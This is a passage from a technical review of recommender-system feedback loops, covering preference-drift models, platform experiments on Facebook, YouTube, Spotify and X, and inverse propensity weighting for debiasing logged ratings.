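Here γ is the user's sensitivity, between 0 and 1, and α is how far the probability can still move. For a positive score, α is one minus the predicted probability, and for a negative score it is the predicted probability. If γ is 0.5 and the score is 0.7, the system predicts 67%, but the true probability is 83%. At a score of −0.7, the system predicts 33% and the true probability is 17%. At a score of 3, the prediction is 95% and the gap is negligible.

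After each round the system adjusts u to reduce its prediction error. On average, the adjustment is

new u = old u + learning rate × sum over items of [probability of showing x × (true − predicted probability) × x]

If tennis has a positive score, the user likes it more than the system predicted, so the system adds some of the tennis list to u. If the score is negative, the user likes tennis less than predicted, and the system subtracts some of it. Each item therefore pushes u further in the direction in which it already leans. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the length of u, written ‖u‖, grows at every step:

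‖u_{t+1}‖ > ‖u_t‖

This holds if u does not start at zero and the items are varied enough to span every dimension of the list. The only value at which u stays constant is zero, where the system predicts 50% for everything, and even the smallest departure from zero grows.

Kalimeris and colleagues then simulated the model with lists of 15 numbers. Some runs used 100,000 artificial items, and others took their starting values from MovieLens film ratings and Yahoo song ratings. The length of u kept growing in every run, for 200 steps with artificial items and 750 with real ones. Predicted probabilities moved towards 1 for items with positive scores and towards 0 for the rest, while recommendations concentrated on items close to the user's starting tastes. A higher β made recommendations concentrate faster, and a higher γ also made the user's tastes change faster.

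Other runs included a rare type of item, representing problematic content, and users who initially leaned towards it. The rare type's share of recommendations kept rising even when it made up only 0.1% of the items. Ordinary items that resembled it gained exposure first, which then led to more exposure for the rare type.

These results follow almost directly from the assumption about users. The equation for the gap applies to every item at every step, so whenever the system raises its prediction to match the user's true liking, that liking rises further. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, point out that this may get the causes wrong, because the system's estimate acts directly on the user's true preferences, so changing it alters the user's liking even for a video they have never seen. This direct effect also helps to explain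 why lower learning rates reduced the amplification in the simulations, since the user's preferences change more slowly when the system's estimates do. If users were slightly less extreme than predicted, the same calculation with its sign reversed would make u shrink towards zero, at least for small learning rates.

The lemma rules out a stable resting point, but it does not prove unlimited growth. The sequence 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, ... also rises at every step, yet it never reaches 1. The lemma holds for any learning rates, including ones that shrink so quickly that u approaches a finite length. Even with a constant rate, growth can almost stall, because the drift function shrinks toward zero at high scores. In the simplest case of one item and a one-number list, with γ at 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the score takes about 8,000 updates to reach 3 and about 12 million to reach 4. Growth can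 last longer with many items, since some will still have moderate scores. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the rate of divergence open.

### Other ways for tastes to respond

Curmei and colleagues also consider it implausible that interests have no limit in the model of Jiang and colleagues. Part of this objection concerns only the choice of scale, because an infinite μ corresponds to a click probability of 1 and the theorems also hold on a scale with end points. But the model still predicts that a user will become almost certain to click on a favoured item, and Curmei and colleagues doubt that real behaviour ever becomes so one-sided.

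Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a user's preferences as a vector that changes direction but not length. Seeing an item q adds η × (p · q) × q to the user's preferences p, which moves them towards items they like and away from items they dislike. The result is then scaled back to length 1. If η is 0.1 and the user's liking for an item, p · q, starts at 0.1 out of a possible 1, it reaches 0.996 after the item is recommended 50 times. A recommender can therefore get nearly perfect ratings by repeating almost any item that the user mildly likes. If there are fewer items than users, people with different tastes end up drawn to the same items, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

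Randomness helps more here than in the model of Jiang and colleagues. Recommending a suitable random mix of items on either side of a user's initial preferences can keep those preferences roughly in place. The system needs a wide enough choice of items and an estimate of the initial preferences, and the proof assumes that the user becomes less impressionable over time.

People may also have a starting point that keeps pulling them back. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a reader with an opinion between −1 and 1 on a single issue and articles that take one side or the other. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes this as one of the first models of the full loop. In one set of simulations, the opinion changes as follows:

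new opinion = 0.15 × original opinion + 0.70 × current opinion + 0.15 × article's position

The recommender favours the side with the higher click rate so far and shows it 95% of the time. A reader who starts at 0.30 settles near 0.60 if the system comes to favour the positive side and near −0.30 if it comes to favour the negative side. With an even mix of articles, the same reader would settle near 0.15, so the recommender shifts the opinion by 0.45 in either direction. Chance in the early clicks can decide the direction. The system gets more clicks when the reader's opinion is stronger, since the reader clicks on about 77% of articles at 0.60 but only about 64% at −0.30.

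A survey could miss such shifts. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) reports that in a model of this loop, individuals' opinions can change a great deal while the population's distribution of opinions stays the same. This could happen if as many people moved left as right.

Users may also resist the influence of recommendations. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) includes a policy under which users click less over time and eventually stop, after which recommendations no longer influence their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to people who try to limit their own drift by choosing whether to consume recommended content.

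Even when users are pulled back towards their original opinions, their opinions can become unstable if the recommender can push harder than that pull. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, every article has the same strength. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, let the recommender choose both the strength and the direction of what it shows to a network of users whose opinions would settle without recommendations. The recommender's objective is engagement, measured as agreement between recommendation and opinion, minus penalties for outcomes such as polarization and very strong recommendations. If the penalties are too weak, the policy that scores best can make opinions unstable, and in some cases no best policy exists. In the simplest version, the penalties on opinions that guarantee a well-behaved solution grow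 with the square of the weight on engagement if the penalty on strong recommendations stays the same.

Satiation reverses the basic mechanism, since people tire of what they have just had. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues model this in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020). In their model, each exposure adds to a stock of satiation, part of which wears off at every step, and enjoyment is a base level minus a multiple of that stock. If the base and the multiple are both 3, each play of a song adds 1 to the stock, and half the stock wears off at each step, then four plays in a row give enjoyment of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Skipping the fourth play would raise enjoyment of the next one to about 1.7.

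If all the items are alike, a recommender that always picks what the user would enjoy most at that moment will rotate through the whole pool, and Leqi and colleagues prove that no other policy does better. Accurate prediction therefore produces variety, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' model it speeds up narrowing. When items differ, the same policy may repeat a favourite when a pause would have been better. Satiation is temporary and leaves the user's base level of enjoyment unchanged, so it is arguably not a preference shift.

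Curmei and colleagues compare three psychological laws. Under mere exposure, people come to like whatever they see often. Under operant conditioning, their preferences shift towards items that beat their recent expectations and away from items that disappoint. Under hedonic adaptation, their preferences return to a baseline whatever they see. Their equations keep preferences within bounds under any of the three laws, or a mixture of them, for every possible sequence of recommendations.

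The outcome depends on how recommendations change preferences. With a recommender that always shows its top prediction, mere exposure narrows the user's preferences to a single item. Conditioning produces cycles in which the user grows enthusiastic about something, gets bored and moves on to something else. Adaptation returns the user's preferences to their baseline. Curmei and colleagues also tested a policy that keeps pushing preferences in the direction they are already moving. Under mere exposure, it achieved higher engagement and more varied consumption than ordinary softmax, so a user's history can be varied even when the recommender has changed their preferences.

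### Which law do people follow?

Laboratory experiments support more than one of these laws. In a study that Curmei and colleagues cite, people looked repeatedly at pictures of invented products, and each extra viewing raised their rating of a product's proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. A modeller can't infer from either result how a year of recommended videos affects someone.

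The models of taste change don't include a measurement of how recommendations affect users' interests. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that studying degeneration reliably would require a good proxy for users' hidden interests. Kalimeris and colleagues took starting tastes from real ratings but chose the drift function themselves, and their field experiment at Facebook tested a remedy, not the function. Suppose a viewer's click rate on tennis videos rises from 50% to 73% over a month. Interest that grows with clicks would produce that rise, but so would mere exposure or recovery from having watched too much tennis earlier.

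Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* for more formal models of how AI systems and users affect each other, and list measurability among the factors to consider when designing one. Curmei and colleagues' method for building such models includes a test against data from a working recommender, but they note that they did not run this test.

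## How strong are these effects on real platforms?

Simulations let the modeller choose how strongly users react to recommendations, so researchers have to study real platforms to measure the actual effects. These studies show that changing a recommender policy changes what people see, sometimes by a lot, and also what they click and play. The evidence is mixed on whether consumption becomes narrower. Effects on political attitudes have mostly been too small to detect, with an important exception on X (formerly Twitter).

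Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. Critics of recommenders often warn of a "filter bubble", but Tech Policy Press' *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* lists many definitions of the term, which make findings about it hard to compare. Every personalized home page creates a filter bubble if the term means a personal universe of information for each user, but a researcher who defines it as a loss of diversity has to show that something became less varied. Checking whether each study measured exposure, behaviour or attitudes helps in comparing them.

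### What recommenders show people

Kalimeris and colleagues, whose theory predicts ever stronger preferences, also ran a three-week trial on Facebook's video recommender. It concerned videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed but which some users might find objectionable, especially after seeing many of them. The researchers used a classifier to find people for whom such videos made up, on average, more than 25% of what they watched over a week. They put about 37,000 of these people in a treatment group and as many in a control group. For the treatment group, the system multiplied the score of each borderline video by 0.1 before choosing what to show.

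The two groups saw about the same number of borderline videos at the start. The treatment group then saw progressively fewer than the control group, and its overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%. Kalimeris and colleagues give no margin of error for that figure.

The treatment was meant to reduce exposure, so the fall in exposure isn't evidence of a feedback loop. The rise in interactions is more informative, because it suggests that the usual policy had been showing these people more borderline videos than would maximize their engagement. But the trial did not measure what users wanted before or after the treatment. They may have grown tired of the videos, or may never have liked them much. The trial also did not test the remedy from the simulations, which was to make the model learn more slowly. Kalimeris and colleagues thought it infeasible to change the parameters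 of a working system, so they lowered the scores instead.

On YouTube, the main worry has been political extremism. Researchers who record what real people watch can't see what those people would have watched without recommendations. Others send automated accounts to click on recommendations, but have no real person's choices to compare with the results. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two methods. The study used 125 viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Far-right channels dominated 93 of these histories, but only about 1% of histories in the larger sample.

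For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. The first bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The second always took the top video in the sidebar, the third picked a sidebar video at random, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. If the recommender were leading people to more extreme videos, the three bots that followed it should have watched more partisan videos than the real person did.

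The four bots differed little for people who watched centrist channels, but for far-right viewers the recommendations were more moderate than the person's own choices. This gap was larger for people with more far-right videos among their first 60 videos. Ten extra far-right videos were associated with a gap 0.02 to 0.03 larger, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08.

A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when someone's viewing does. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 to 40 centrist videos, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

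These findings apply to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender and said that the change had reduced watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days. A more serious limit is that Hosseinmardi and colleagues define user preference as the difference between what the real person watched and what a recommendation-following bot watched. The real person had used YouTube before the experiment and probably found some of those videos through its recommendations. The method separates that person's present choices from present recommendations, but if earlier recommendations had given the person a taste for far-right videos, it would count the taste as the person's own.

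The result may also be specific to YouTube. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed with those from a chronological one. The engagement-based tweets were more partisan by 0.24 standard deviations, more hostile to the other political side by the same amount, and angrier by 0.47. Reading them made users feel worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations, but this was a reaction to particular tweets and may not last.

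### What people watch and play

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a Spotify experiment on whether personalized recommendations reduce the variety of what people play. The experiment included 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, they all had a shelf of ten recommended podcasts near the top of the app's home page. In the control group, the shelf held the ten most popular podcasts among people of the user's gender, age group and country. In the treatment group, a neural network chose the ten podcasts, based mainly on the user's music history.

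Personalizing the podcast shelf increased podcast streams per user by 28.9%. The gain came from a 36% rise in the number of people who listened to podcasts. People who would have listened either way played slightly fewer podcasts when the shelf was personalized.

Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each listener's podcasts with Shannon entropy, calculated over 13 categories such as comedy and true crime. Entropy is 0 if everything a person plays is in one category, 0.50 if the split between two categories is 80 to 20, and 0.69 if it is even. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalization. Personalization had also drawn in new listeners, so the two groups were not quite comparable. For people who would have listened anyway, Holtz and colleagues estimated that personalization still lowered entropy by 0.07.

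Part of this fall may be an artefact of how Spotify labels podcasts. A show can have several category tags, and the analysis divides each stream evenly among them. Someone who plays only one show therefore has an entropy of 1.39 if it is tagged as comedy, educational, family and stories, but 0 if it is tagged only as comedy. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall comes from people choosing shows with fewer tags.

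Personalization made listeners more different from one another, by 6% on Holtz and colleagues' measure, and spread streams more evenly across podcasts. The Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.69 to 0.64. This is the reverse of the diversity paradox, largely because the control shelf showed the same ten hits to everyone in a demographic group. Almost any personalized shelf would have spread attention more widely. Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, where introducing a recommender left individual variety unchanged or higher but reduced variety across the market.

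The trial also increased podcast streams from other parts of the app, such as search and the user's library, by 10% and reduced their entropy by 3%. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalized recommendations may therefore influence preferences. A simpler explanation is that users were returning to recommended shows they liked. The shelf disappeared as soon as a user played or followed any podcast, so they would often have had to find those shows again elsewhere in the app.

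The follow-up is also evidence against a lasting change in taste. Holtz and colleagues tracked the same users until mid-July, and the differences between the groups shrank quickly after the trial, and some disappeared. Spotify removed the shelf for a few weeks and then gave everyone the personalized version, so only the first weeks of the follow-up offer a clean comparison. The trial also didn't test a feedback loop, because Spotify computed the recommendations from data collected before the trial and did not update them.

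Observational studies cover longer periods, but the people in them choose how much to rely on recommendations. Nguyen (2014) summarizes one such study of the film site MovieLens, *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014). The study discarded each user's first 15 ratings and the three months that followed them, then divided the rest of the user's history into blocks of ten ratings. It compared users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who never did.

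Recommended films became more alike over time, and so did the films that people rated. But the range of films people rated narrowed less among users who followed recommendations than among those who ignored them. Nguyen's explanation is that people's range naturally narrows as their preferences develop, and that recommendations can slow this down. Another possible explanation is that more adventurous people are more willing to follow recommendations. A decline in variety among a recommender's users doesn't show that the recommender caused it, because variety also declined among users who ignored the recommendations.

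On Spotify, by contrast, the vast majority of users found more varied songs through search or their own collections than through radio stations and ready-made playlists. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users over 28 days in July 2019. The researchers measured how similar each person's songs were to one another, using a map that places songs close together if people often put them in the same playlists.

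Over a year, users whose listening became more varied also shifted away from programmed music, which includes playlists compiled by human editors as well as recommendations. Anderson and colleagues say they can't tell whether recommendations cause narrower listening. People may turn to a radio station when they want more of the same, and search when they want something new. In a separate randomized experiment, recommendations worked better for people with narrow tastes, which gives those people more reason to use them.

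*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) compares people who use Spotify with people who don't, and finds that adopting it expands the range of music people play. Wider listening alone would be expected to increase the overlap between users, but after adjusting for it, adoption makes their listening less alike. The effects grow over time and are larger for heavy users. This is evidence against homogenization, but the study measures the effect of the whole service, including a vast catalogue that people can search for themselves.

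These results conflict less than they seem to, because they compare recommendations with different alternatives. A personalized shelf can offer less variety than a list of hits or a person's own searches, even if the service as a whole leads people to hear more kinds of music than they did before joining. We therefore can't infer much about the size of the effect in one comparison from its size in another.

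### Attitudes after half an hour and after seven weeks

The most controlled evidence on attitudes comes from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The team, which includes Chaney and Stewart, who co-wrote the 2018 simulation of homogenization, recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on a site that looked like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, for 23 minutes on average. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. A balanced algorithm offered two videos on each side of the issue, and a slanted one offered three that agreed with the last video and one that disagreed.

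The slanted algorithm raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12. Someone choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the videos on offer had changed. People also preferred their own side, choosing its videos 4 to 5 points more often than they would have at random.

Their attitudes changed little. Liu and colleagues combined answers about each policy into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. The slanted algorithm had a detectable effect on the score in only two comparisons, both in the third experiment. Conservatives became more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who began with a conservative video by 0.05. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably did not miss a large immediate shift. In the fourth experiment, 1,032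 people watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage. Those whose videos became steadily more extreme ended with much the same attitudes as those whose videos stayed at one level.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. This considerably changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

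Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, point out that switching an algorithm off may do nothing if its earlier effects persist. They therefore tested both switching it on and switching it off, with 4,965 US users of X in summer 2023. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and the rest used the chronological one. They randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The table gives the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with people who began on the same feed and stayed there.

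| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans emphasize | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All five effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. On a combined index of political views, switching on moved people in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Party identification did not change, and neither did the difference in people's feelings towards the two parties.

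Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media, and users exposed to it began to follow conservative activists. If they later switched the algorithm off, those activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feed. An early recommendation can therefore keep affecting what users see through a list of followed accounts that they appear to have chosen freely.

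The comparison between the two directions has a weakness, however. Gauthier and colleagues randomized who would switch feeds, but not which feed people started on. The people who started on the chronological feed had rejected X's default, and they may respond differently to an algorithm for reasons unrelated to their past exposure. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm changed this group's views, but not that it had already changed everyone else's.

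In another independent experiment on X, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to the other party up or down the feed. This affected how people felt about the two parties, even though replacing the whole feed did not.

### User choice or slow change?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences matter most and that popular accounts of algorithmic manipulation are overstated. They note that when the right-wing social network Parler shut down, its users found similar material elsewhere. The MovieLens study also fits this reading, as do the participants in Liu and colleagues' study who favoured videos from their own side. How varied a person's music listening is also seems to be a fairly stable trait. Anderson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between users' variety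 scores a year apart, not far below the 0.72 between consecutive months.

Others reply that short trials can't detect slow change, especially in people who have already used these systems for years. If a recommender had its main effect in someone's first months on a platform, researchers running a later trial would mistake the result for that person's own preference. The experiment on X gives this objection some support. Liu and colleagues themselves say they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or in a small group of susceptible people.

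The researchers offer two reasons to think 23 minutes was long enough to find an effect. They reviewed comparable experiments in the same journal and found that the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of those experiments had strong effects. They also detected an effect from the first video in their own study. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

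The long-run effect depends largely on whether small effects add up. Suppose one session moves someone's attitude by 0.001 on the scale of Liu and colleagues, far too little for them to detect. If nothing wears off, 100 sessions move it by 0.1, twice the largest effect of the slanted algorithm. If half of the accumulated change wears off before each new session, the total never exceeds 0.002. Measuring a single session can't distinguish these cases. The quick fading on Spotify suggests that some effects do wear off, and the persistent follows on X show one way others might last. The limits of short trials are a good reason to doubt that the effect is zero, but not evidence that it is large.

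"User choice" is also ambiguous, since it can mean what people click on or what they would endorse. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 US users and attributed the mismatch between feeds and users' values to tensions in how people engage. People may click on posts that express values they would not endorse, so even if clicks explain most of what a feed shows, the feed may not give them what they want.

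### One model and one catalogue

Barlacchi and colleagues list three obstacles to studying feedback loops on real platforms: companies control the data, observation periods are short, and results are hard to reproduce. Even a company with full access and plenty of time would face another obstacle, because the treatment and control groups in an ordinary trial use the same platform, and what one group does can change what the other sees.

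The earlier example of videos A and B, which start with 6 and 4 clicks, shows how this distorts a result. Suppose the site shows each video in proportion to the square of its clicks. It tests showing them in proportion to the clicks themselves on 10% of its users, while everyone's clicks go into one shared count. In the first 100 recommendations, the control group sees A 69% of the time and the treatment group sees it 60% of the time.

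Most of the new clicks come from the control group, so A's share of the shared count rises from 60% to 67%. In the next round, the proportional policy therefore shows A to the treatment group 67% of the time, while the control group sees it 80% of the time, so the trial measures a difference of 13 percentage points. If the whole site had switched, A would have stayed at 60% on average, compared with 81% if nobody had, so the real difference is 21 points. After one round of retraining, the trial underestimates the effect by more than a third.

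A trial can also overstate a policy's benefit. In a shop with limited stock, a policy that increases sales to the treatment group may leave less for the control group. The measured benefit would then include the control group's lost sales.

If a company trained a separate model on each group's data alone, a small group's model would have little data and predict less well, so the trial would mix the effect of the new policy with the effect of a worse model. The groups would also still share a catalogue, and video makers and musicians respond to their total audience, which depends mostly on the policy applied to most users. Liu and colleagues note that their experiments, like nearly all research on YouTube, hold the supply of videos largely fixed.

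Randomizing whole countries would separate the groups better, since many creators and their audiences are in the same country. But there are few countries, and they differ in many ways, so only a large effect could be detected.

The experiments on Facebook, Spotify and X therefore measure how a policy affects some individuals while the platform around them stays much the same. Their results are suited to predicting how one person would respond to a different feed, but poorly suited to estimating popularity amplification, which builds up through everyone's clicks. Longer trials would help measure slow changes in individuals, and Spotify already keeps some users out of its home-page experiments for long periods. But even those users would still get recommendations from models trained on everyone else's behavior.

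## What does inverse propensity weighting correct, and what does it need?

A platform can correct part of the distortion in its log if it knows each response's propensity, the probability that the response would be recorded. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) divides each recorded response by its propensity, so responses to rarely shown items count for more. Many papers call this method inverse propensity scoring.

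### Two items and 1,000 impressions

Suppose a user likes item A with probability 0.5 and item B with probability 0.6, and clicks whenever they like what they see. The system shows one item at a time and picks A 90% of the time. After 1,000 impressions, A has about 450 clicks and B has about 60. A recommender trained on these totals would favour A, although the user prefers B.

| | Item A | Item B |
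|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Clicks | 450 | 60 |
| Clicks divided by propensity | 500 | 600 |
| Estimated probability of liking the item | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Each click on B counts as ten, because B had a chance to earn a click in only one impression out of ten.

With one user and two items, dividing each item's clicks by the number of times it appeared gives the same answer as weighting, but it gives the wrong answer when the policy shows an item mainly to people who like it. Suppose a site has 1,000 tennis fans, 80% of whom would click on a tennis clip, and 1,000 other users, 20% of whom would. The policy shows the clip to 90% of the fans and 10% of the others, and gets 720 clicks from fans and 20 from the rest. The click rate among users who saw the clip is 74%, but only 50% of all users would click. Weighting divides each group's clicks by the share of that group who saw the clip,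 which gives 720 / 0.9 + 20 / 0.1 = 1,000 clicks from 2,000 users, or the correct 50%.

### Why dividing by the propensity works

Let δ(u, i) be whatever an engineer wants to average over users and items, such as the squared error of a predicted rating. With U users and I items, the average wanted is

(1 / (U × I)) × sum of δ(u, i) over all pairs

The log contains only some of the pairs. Let O(u, i) be 1 if the log has user u's response to item i and 0 if it doesn't, and let P(u, i) be the probability that it is 1. The usual practice is to average over the recorded pairs:

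sum of O(u, i) × δ(u, i) / sum of O(u, i)

In a large log, this comes close to an average in which each pair counts in proportion to P(u, i). It is biased whenever the propensity is related to δ, for example if a model makes its worst errors on films that people dislike and people rarely rate those films. IPW instead uses

(1 / (U × I)) × sum of O(u, i) × δ(u, i) / P(u, i)

Across all the logs that the same process could have produced, the average of O(u, i) is P(u, i). This cancels the P(u, i) that the weighting divides by, leaving the average we want. This holds even if one response makes another more likely.

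The same weights work for training. In matrix factorization, the engineer divides each recorded error by its propensity before summing them, and otherwise trains the model as usual.

A log that lists clicks but not impressions needs a further adjustment. In the example, B has 60 clicks in 1,000 impressions, and without a record of what the system showed, the other 940 all look like rejections. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) gives a correction that counts a click with propensity θ as 1/θ positive examples and 1 − 1/θ negative ones. For B, θ is 0.1, so each click adds ten positive examples and removes nine negative ones. The 60 clicks become 600 positive examples, and the negative examples fall from 940 to the correct number, 400.

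### From medical treatment to film ratings

Statisticians had long used IPW in survey sampling and in studies of medical treatments. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to matrix factorization. The paper compared showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases researchers see only the outcome of the treatment given.

Their opening example is an imaginary film site where horror lovers give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, romance lovers do the reverse, and everyone gives dramas three. People mostly rate films they like. Suppose each user rates 50 of the 100 films they love, 10 of the 100 dramas and 1 of the 100 films they hate. Program X predicts every rating correctly except that it gives dramas five stars. Program Y gets the dramas right but gives five stars to the films the user hates.

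Over all 300 films, X is wrong by an average of 0.67 stars and Y by 1.33. Over the 61 rated films, the averages are 0.33 for X and only 0.07 for Y, because the log contains just one of Y's mistakes. The plain average over rated films therefore makes Y look more accurate than X, although it is less accurate. IPW multiplies that one mistake by 100 and recovers the true average errors.

Schnabel and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation based on MovieLens, where they filled in all the missing ratings and then revealed 5% of the ratings, mostly high ones. One set of predictions turned some one-star ratings into fives, and another turned the same number of four-star ratings into fives. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The plain average over the revealed ratings put them at 0.011 and 0.173, while the IPW estimates matched both true errors to three decimal places.

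The researchers then tested the method on two datasets that include ratings of randomly chosen items. In the Yahoo data, 15,400 people rated songs they had picked themselves, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs. For the Coat data, 290 paid online workers shopped for a coat in a simulated store, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The researchers trained matrix factorization on the self-chosen ratings and tested it on the random ones. On Yahoo, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989, which lowers a typical error from about 1.4 stars to 1.0. On Coat, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.202 to 1.093.

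### Where the Yahoo gain comes from

The Yahoo result depended on data from outside the log. To estimate the propensities, Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, and compared how common each star rating was in that sample and in the log. If one-star ratings make up 50% of the random sample but 25% of the log, a one-star rating is half as likely as average to enter the log, so it gets twice the average weight.

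Few companies have such a random sample. A common method that doesn't need one treats an item's popularity as its propensity. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (Saito, 2020) and *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with several ways of estimating propensities, including this one. In both studies, it did slightly worse on the Yahoo data than no weighting.

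| Mean squared error on Yahoo | No weighting | Propensities from item popularity | Propensities from random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabel and colleagues | 1.891 | not tested | 0.989 |
| Saito | 1.907 | 1.940 | 1.055 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.830 | 1.943 | 0.989 |

Much of the gain may come from learning that people dislike most songs. In the rating distribution that Huang and colleagues give for the Yahoo data, 51% of ratings are one star and the average is about 1.8. Predicting 1.8 for every song and user would then already give a mean squared error of about 1.1.

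A recommender also has to put the right items at the top, and weighting didn't improve that here. Saito scored how well each model ranked a user's three best items, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Yahoo, the score was 0.351 both without weighting and with the propensities from random ratings. On Coat, it fell slightly with weighting, from 0.291 to 0.284. The large improvement in predicted ratings therefore doesn't show that users would have received better recommendations.

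### Every item needs a chance, and someone has to know it

IPW is unbiased only if every relevant response has some chance of entering the log, a condition called positivity or overlap. If the system in the first example had always shown A, the log would contain no clicks on B, and reweighting could not estimate how often people would have clicked on it. A policy that shows everyone the same 20 top-scoring items violates this condition for the rest of the catalogue.

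The other condition is that engineers know the propensities or can estimate them well. They can know them exactly if the system picks items at random with set probabilities and records those probabilities. If they misjudge B's propensity as 0.2 instead of 0.1, they will estimate its appeal at 0.3, and A will look better again. If they put it at 0.05, the estimate is 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. In general, the bias is the average over all pairs of

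δ(u, i) × (1 − true propensity / estimated propensity)

ignoring its sign. Schnabel and colleagues argue that the estimates don't have to be perfect, only better than assuming that every response is equally likely. In their simulations, weighting beat the plain average even with poor estimates. The later Yahoo results show that a plausible method can fail to clear that bar.

Popularity is a poor substitute partly because an item can be popular either because the system showed it often or because people like it. Popularity also ignores the ratings. Huang and colleagues estimated propensities from both the item and the rating, which reduced the error on Yahoo to 0.963 but again required random ratings. In their simulations, correcting for the item or the rating alone worked well only when that factor dominated.

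Even a detailed propensity model can produce inaccurate probabilities. If it assigns a propensity of 95% to a group of responses, about 95% of them should be in the log. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation*, found that propensities often don't match the observed frequencies, and that adjusting them to match improved predictions of what users would buy or otherwise act on after a click.

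Causes that the site can't observe are a harder problem. Suppose people mention a film only to friends who will probably love it. Those friends are more likely both to watch the film and to rate it highly, so their ratings are unrepresentative in a way that engineers can't explain from the site's records. Luo and colleagues point out that engineers can check overlap against the data but can't test the assumption that no such hidden cause exists. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two partial solutions. Researchers can assume a limit on how far hidden causes could shift the propensities and work out the consequences, or they can add a dataset that is free of such causes.

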